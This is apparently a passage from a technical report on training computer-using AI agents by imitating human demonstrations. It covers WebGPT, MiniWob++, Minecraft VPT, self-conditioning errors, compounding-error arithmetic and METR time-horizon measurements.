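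The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of answers, and trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict their choices. In reinforcement learning, they trained the clone further to earn higher scores from the reward model. In "best of 64", they left the clone unchanged, had it answer each question 64 times, and used the reward model to pick one answer. People preferred the answers from reinforcement learning to the plain clone's 58 per cent of the time, and the best-of-64 answers 68 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that many attempts help because nobody can predict what a search will turn up, and the reward model can score each attempt after the search is done.

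People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 per cent of the time. The plain clone was probably worse than its demonstrators. The reward model treats the difference between two answers' scores as the log-odds that people will prefer one to the other. If human judgements fit that scale, the figures of 68 and 56 per cent imply that people would have preferred the plain clone's answers to the demonstrators' only about 37 per cent of the time.

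### A clone that could click but not log in

Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, used far more data on much shorter tasks. Their benchmark, MiniWob++, consists of 104 browser exercises, from clicking a button to booking a flight. The researchers paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations, about 6,300 hours of work. The agent received an image of the screen and the text of the page and controlled a mouse and keyboard.

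Humphreys and colleagues trained their main agent by cloning and reinforcement learning at the same time, and a comparison agent by cloning alone. The table gives average scores on some of the tasks, where 1 is the best possible.

| Task | Cloning alone | Cloning and reinforcement learning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a button | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Click a sequence of buttons | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
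| Choose a date | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Log in | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Book a flight | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Use a Unix terminal | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.88 |

The main agent matched the human average across all the tasks. Reinforcement learning alone did much worse, because a program that starts by clicking at random almost never books the right flight, so it has no success to learn from. With only about six hours of human recordings, the combined method did no better than reinforcement learning alone.

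Humphreys and colleagues do not explain why the pure clone did so badly. One possible cause is that the network received its own previous action as an input, which can lead to causal confusion. It may also have contributed that the researchers discarded the roughly 5 per cent of demonstrations that ended in failure, much as Nechyba deleted the stretches in which his drivers left the road. Demonstrations in which someone corrected a mistake could remain, but the researchers do not report how many there were. They trained each version only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

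### Learning Minecraft from videos

Online videos of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools, do not record which keys the players pressed. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid players to record 1,962 hours of play along with their mouse and keyboard movements. They used these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, and trained a clone on that video to predict each action from past frames only.

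The labelling network uses the next observation to infer the action that caused it. That relationship misled people who fitted pilot models, but it is what labelling videos requires. Baker and colleagues found that the labelling network needed about a hundredth of the data that a clone did, which they attribute to the game's mechanics being much simpler than human behaviour. They cite *Learning to Fly*, the Cessna study, among earlier work on imitation, but the parallel with pilot models is this report's inference.

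The clone learned to chop down trees, swim and hunt, but it was slow to make anything. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the paid players made 5.44. A skilled player needs about 50 seconds and 970 actions to make one. Further cloning on a narrower set of recordings, in which people had ten minutes to build a simple house, raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, and the clone also began to make stone tools. Much of its earlier weakness therefore came from imitating everything players do, most of which has nothing to do with crafting.

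Reinforcement learning took the agent further. It started from a clone that had received extra training on videos of the early game. Baker and colleagues then rewarded it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get. The agent practised for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 25 years of play.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | Agent | People |
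|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

An agent that started from random behaviour earned almost no reward, since even collecting one log takes 60 consecutive presses of the same button. Practice could also make the clone lose skills it had learned but would need only later, such as smelting iron, while it improved at chopping wood. The researchers prevented this by penalising the agent for behaving too differently from the original clone. Without the penalty, its progress stalled after about 100,000 games.

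Prediction error was again a poor guide to how well the clone played. Its error on the paid players' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the training videos, but its play did not get noticeably worse, and later versions responded better to further training. Baker and colleagues write that the weak connection between error and performance often slowed their progress.

*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) argues that agents can already click, type and submit forms, but waste effort because they see only the current page. They open irrelevant pages, go back and forth between search results, stop before they reach the answer or leave out required fields. People who use a website often know where to begin and how to tell when they have finished. The paper therefore uses recordings of people to teach agents this knowledge as reusable skills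 rather than individual clicks. Abbeel and colleagues similarly copied the path a helicopter pilot intended and left the stick movements to a controller, although this comparison too is an inference.

### When outputs become inputs

A clone that drives a car affects its later observations by moving the car. An agent built on a language model affects its own input more directly, because the system adds each command or sentence the model produces to the session record, which the model reads before producing the next one. During cloning, every earlier entry in that record came from a person, but in use, more and more of the entries come from the model. This distribution shift occurs even if the web page has not changed.

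When the model reads its own output, it may treat a guess as information or a mistake as an example to follow.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) used a game to analyse the first problem. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. The recordings don't show where the prize is until the expert opens a box. Over many games, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A clone that learns these statistics perfectly will open a box at random and then be certain that the prize is inside. The expert's choice was reliable evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew, but the clone chooses without knowing, so its choice is not evidence.

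A longer game shows how such a clone can become more confident as it fails. The best of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The clone has learned all these numbers but does not know which machine is best today, so it gives each a 20 per cent probability of being the best. It tries machine 3 and wins nothing.

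If the clone reads its own choice as though the expert had made it, the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any other machine, change by a factor of

(0.6 ÷ 0.1) × (0.25 ÷ 0.75) = 2

The first bracket is the evidence from the choice, and the second is the evidence from the loss. With both brackets, the probability for machine 3 rises from 20 to 33 per cent after the first loss and to 50 per cent after the second. But the clone chose the machine blindly, so the first bracket should be left out. Without it, the first loss divides the odds by three, and the probability falls from 20 to about 8 per cent.

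Ortega and colleagues simulated each version of the clone in three runs of 20 rounds. When the clone treated its own choices as evidence, it played one inferior machine 19 times in the first run and settled mostly on another in the third. It found the best machine only in the second run. When the clone did not treat its choices as evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the arithmetic, which does not depend on them.

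In causal inference terms, the clone has to treat its actions as interventions, which means it may learn from an action's effects but not from the fact that it took the action. Ortega and colleagues show that a program with a memory can learn to do this if an expert who knows the hidden facts labels the program's own runs. DAgger collects labels in much the same way, but for a different reason. Its advantage over plain cloning shrinks as the clone gets better at predicting the expert, but if the expert knows something the clone does not, the bias remains however much data the clone has. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, because the recordings do not show what the expert would have done after the clone's choice.

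A clone of a pilot could make the same mistake. In the recordings, a pilot who holds the nose down is probably flying in an updraft. A clone that happens to push the nose down might infer an updraft from its own stick movement and keep pushing. However, the aircraft would soon lose height, and the instruments would show that the inference was wrong. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect little harm when observations quickly reveal what the expert knew. The risk is greater for an agent that guesses a missing travel date, because the booking page may not show that the guess is wrong.

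### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the second problem, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. An earlier mistake does not make the task harder, because a turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

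Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but accuracy fell as the session went on. The best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If it had stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn, its chance of a perfect run would have stayed above 50 per cent for nearly 70 turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether long histories alone reduce accuracy by replacing the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen proportion of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, and it fell further as the proportion of errors increased. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still made more mistakes when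 it contained wrong answers.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains another mistake. The same ability lets a model pick up a task from a few good examples.

Asking the models to check their answers or write out their steps did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns helped. WebGPT received a fresh summary at every step, which may have had a similar benefit, though nobody tested it for this. The problem disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

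There are two plausible reasons, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whatever came before it, which may weaken the habit of continuing the pattern. The reasoning models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Adding numbers is much simpler than using a computer, but Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning was a significant cause of failure in three more realistic tests, which involved household tasks in a text world, general research questions and online shopping.

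### Does success have to fall exponentially?

In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" that language models which produce one word after another are bound to fail on long outputs. If ε is the chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of completing T steps without one is

(1 − ε)^T

An agent with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step would complete a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004 per cent of the time. This assumes that the error rate is constant, the errors are independent and a single error ruins the task.

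Even on those assumptions, the conclusion depends heavily on ε. Sinha and colleagues turn the formula round to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success falls to one half:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε)

If errors are independent, a model that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the task can be 693 steps long for the same chance of success, and at 99.99 per cent it can be 6,931. An improvement that looks negligible in a test of single steps can therefore make a model's longest feasible task ten times longer.

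The assumption that matters most is that an agent never recovers. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes before they do any harm. The chance of success becomes

(1 − ε(1 − r))^T

An agent that makes a mistake on 1 per cent of its steps has a 0.004 per cent chance of completing a 1,000-step task without one. If it repairs 90 per cent of its mistakes, its chance of success rises to 37 per cent, and if it repairs 99 per cent, to 90 per cent. On long tasks, therefore, repairing mistakes can help an agent far more than making slightly fewer of them.

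When errors depend on one another, the success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Self-conditioning makes a long run less likely to succeed than the formula predicts from the first few steps. Success is more likely than predicted if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks that the agent cannot do. Suppose the average error rate is 1 per cent per step, but all the errors fall in one task out of ten. The agent then completes at least 90 per cent of tasks however many steps they have, whereas the formula gives 37 per cent for tasks of 100 steps.

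Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fit this picture better than the formula. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had made independent errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on fewer than 7 per cent of the tasks, and failed in all six on fewer than 5 per cent.

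The effect of task length also differs from the prediction. At a constant error rate per minute, a model that completes 95 per cent of two-minute tasks would complete only 46 per cent of 30-minute tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were harder.

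*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. At the four-month rate, a horizon of one hour becomes 32 hours in 20 months. For the formula to fit this growth, the error rate per minute of human work would have to fall from about 1.2 per cent to 0.04 per cent. These rates are calculated from the trend, not measured, but growth of this kind shows that errors in a long sequence of words do not make an agent's failure at long tasks inevitable.

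The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also measures task difficulty in hours and does not count an agent's steps, so its results do not directly estimate ε.

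These results are also weak evidence about agents trained only on human demonstrations. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The models were weaker at tasks where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

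### When no available policy matches the expert

The log-loss bounds for cloning assume that the expert's policy is among those the program can learn. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyzes the case where it is not, which is called misspecification. The analysis applies both to clones and to language models, which learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word.

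A simple example, not from the paper, shows how minimising log-loss can then select a bad policy. An expert carries out 100 steps in a fixed order, but in one run out of 1,000 a page crashes and the expert presses "Reload". The program can learn only two policies. The rigid policy copies the expert exactly, except that it never presses "Reload". The hedging policy takes the expert's action with 98 per cent probability at every step and otherwise does something else.

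The rigid policy reproduces 99.9 per cent of the expert's runs and the hedging policy only 13 per cent, but the hedging policy scores better on log-loss. The penalty is infinite for a policy that assigns zero probability to something the expert did even once, while the hedging policy's penalty is only about 2 per run. In a 300-step task, the hedging policy would reproduce just 0.2 per cent of the runs and still score better on log-loss.

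The paper proves that, for next-token prediction, the gap between the learned policy and the best available one can grow at least in proportion to the length of the run. It gives little reason to expect that an efficient change to the training objective could do substantially better in the worst case. More recordings would not help, because the limit comes from the set of policies the learner can choose from. The result leaves open whether a program that can question the expert could avoid the problem. The paper also includes the caveat that its measure of misspecification may not be meaningful for training language models on general text.

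Software agents can easily have less information than the people they imitate. WebGPT's demonstrators could remember every page they had read, but the model had only the current summary. If a person's next command depended on something missing from the summary, no policy based on that summary could match the person exactly.

### How software agents differ from cloned pilots

Software agents trained to imitate computer users share several problems with clones of pilots. The recordings may lack examples of people recovering from errors, the people recorded may know things that the agent cannot observe, and the agent's actions affect what it observes next. These parallels and the differences that follow are inferences from separate studies.

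A click either lands on the button or misses it, so a clone can match it exactly. The theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues, in which tiny errors in a continuous action grow exponentially, does not apply to a list of commands. Even mouse movements need only limited precision. Humphreys and colleagues divided each side of the screen into 51 positions, and a click slightly off the centre of a button has the same effect as one at the centre.

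Many mistakes are also easy to reverse. WebGPT could leave an unhelpful page with a single command, while a pilot who banks too far has to fly the aircraft back. In DAgger's guarantee, a mistake does less harm the faster the expert could recover from it, and on a web page recovery often takes one step. But a payment is harder to take back than a search, and the Minecraft agent could die and lose everything it had collected.

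A web page usually doesn't change until the agent acts, so the agent can reason for a minute before it clicks. Half a second of extra delay would make it impossible for a clone to control McRuer and Krendel's unstable aircraft. Most software agents can therefore reason before each action, which removed self-conditioning in Qwen3, but a clone in a fast control loop cannot. Some computer tasks do depend on timing. Humphreys and colleagues' agent scored nothing on a game that required it to repeat a sequence of flashing buttons, because it looked at the screen only about twice a second and missed some of the flashes.

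Software agents can practise far more than would be possible in a real aircraft. The Minecraft agent could die in any of its 1.3 million games and lose only computing time. Practice puts an agent into the situations that its own mistakes create and rewards it for getting out of them, so it can learn recoveries that nobody demonstrated. But practice requires a reliable way to score the result, which is much easier to provide for a diamond pickaxe than for a new research direction.
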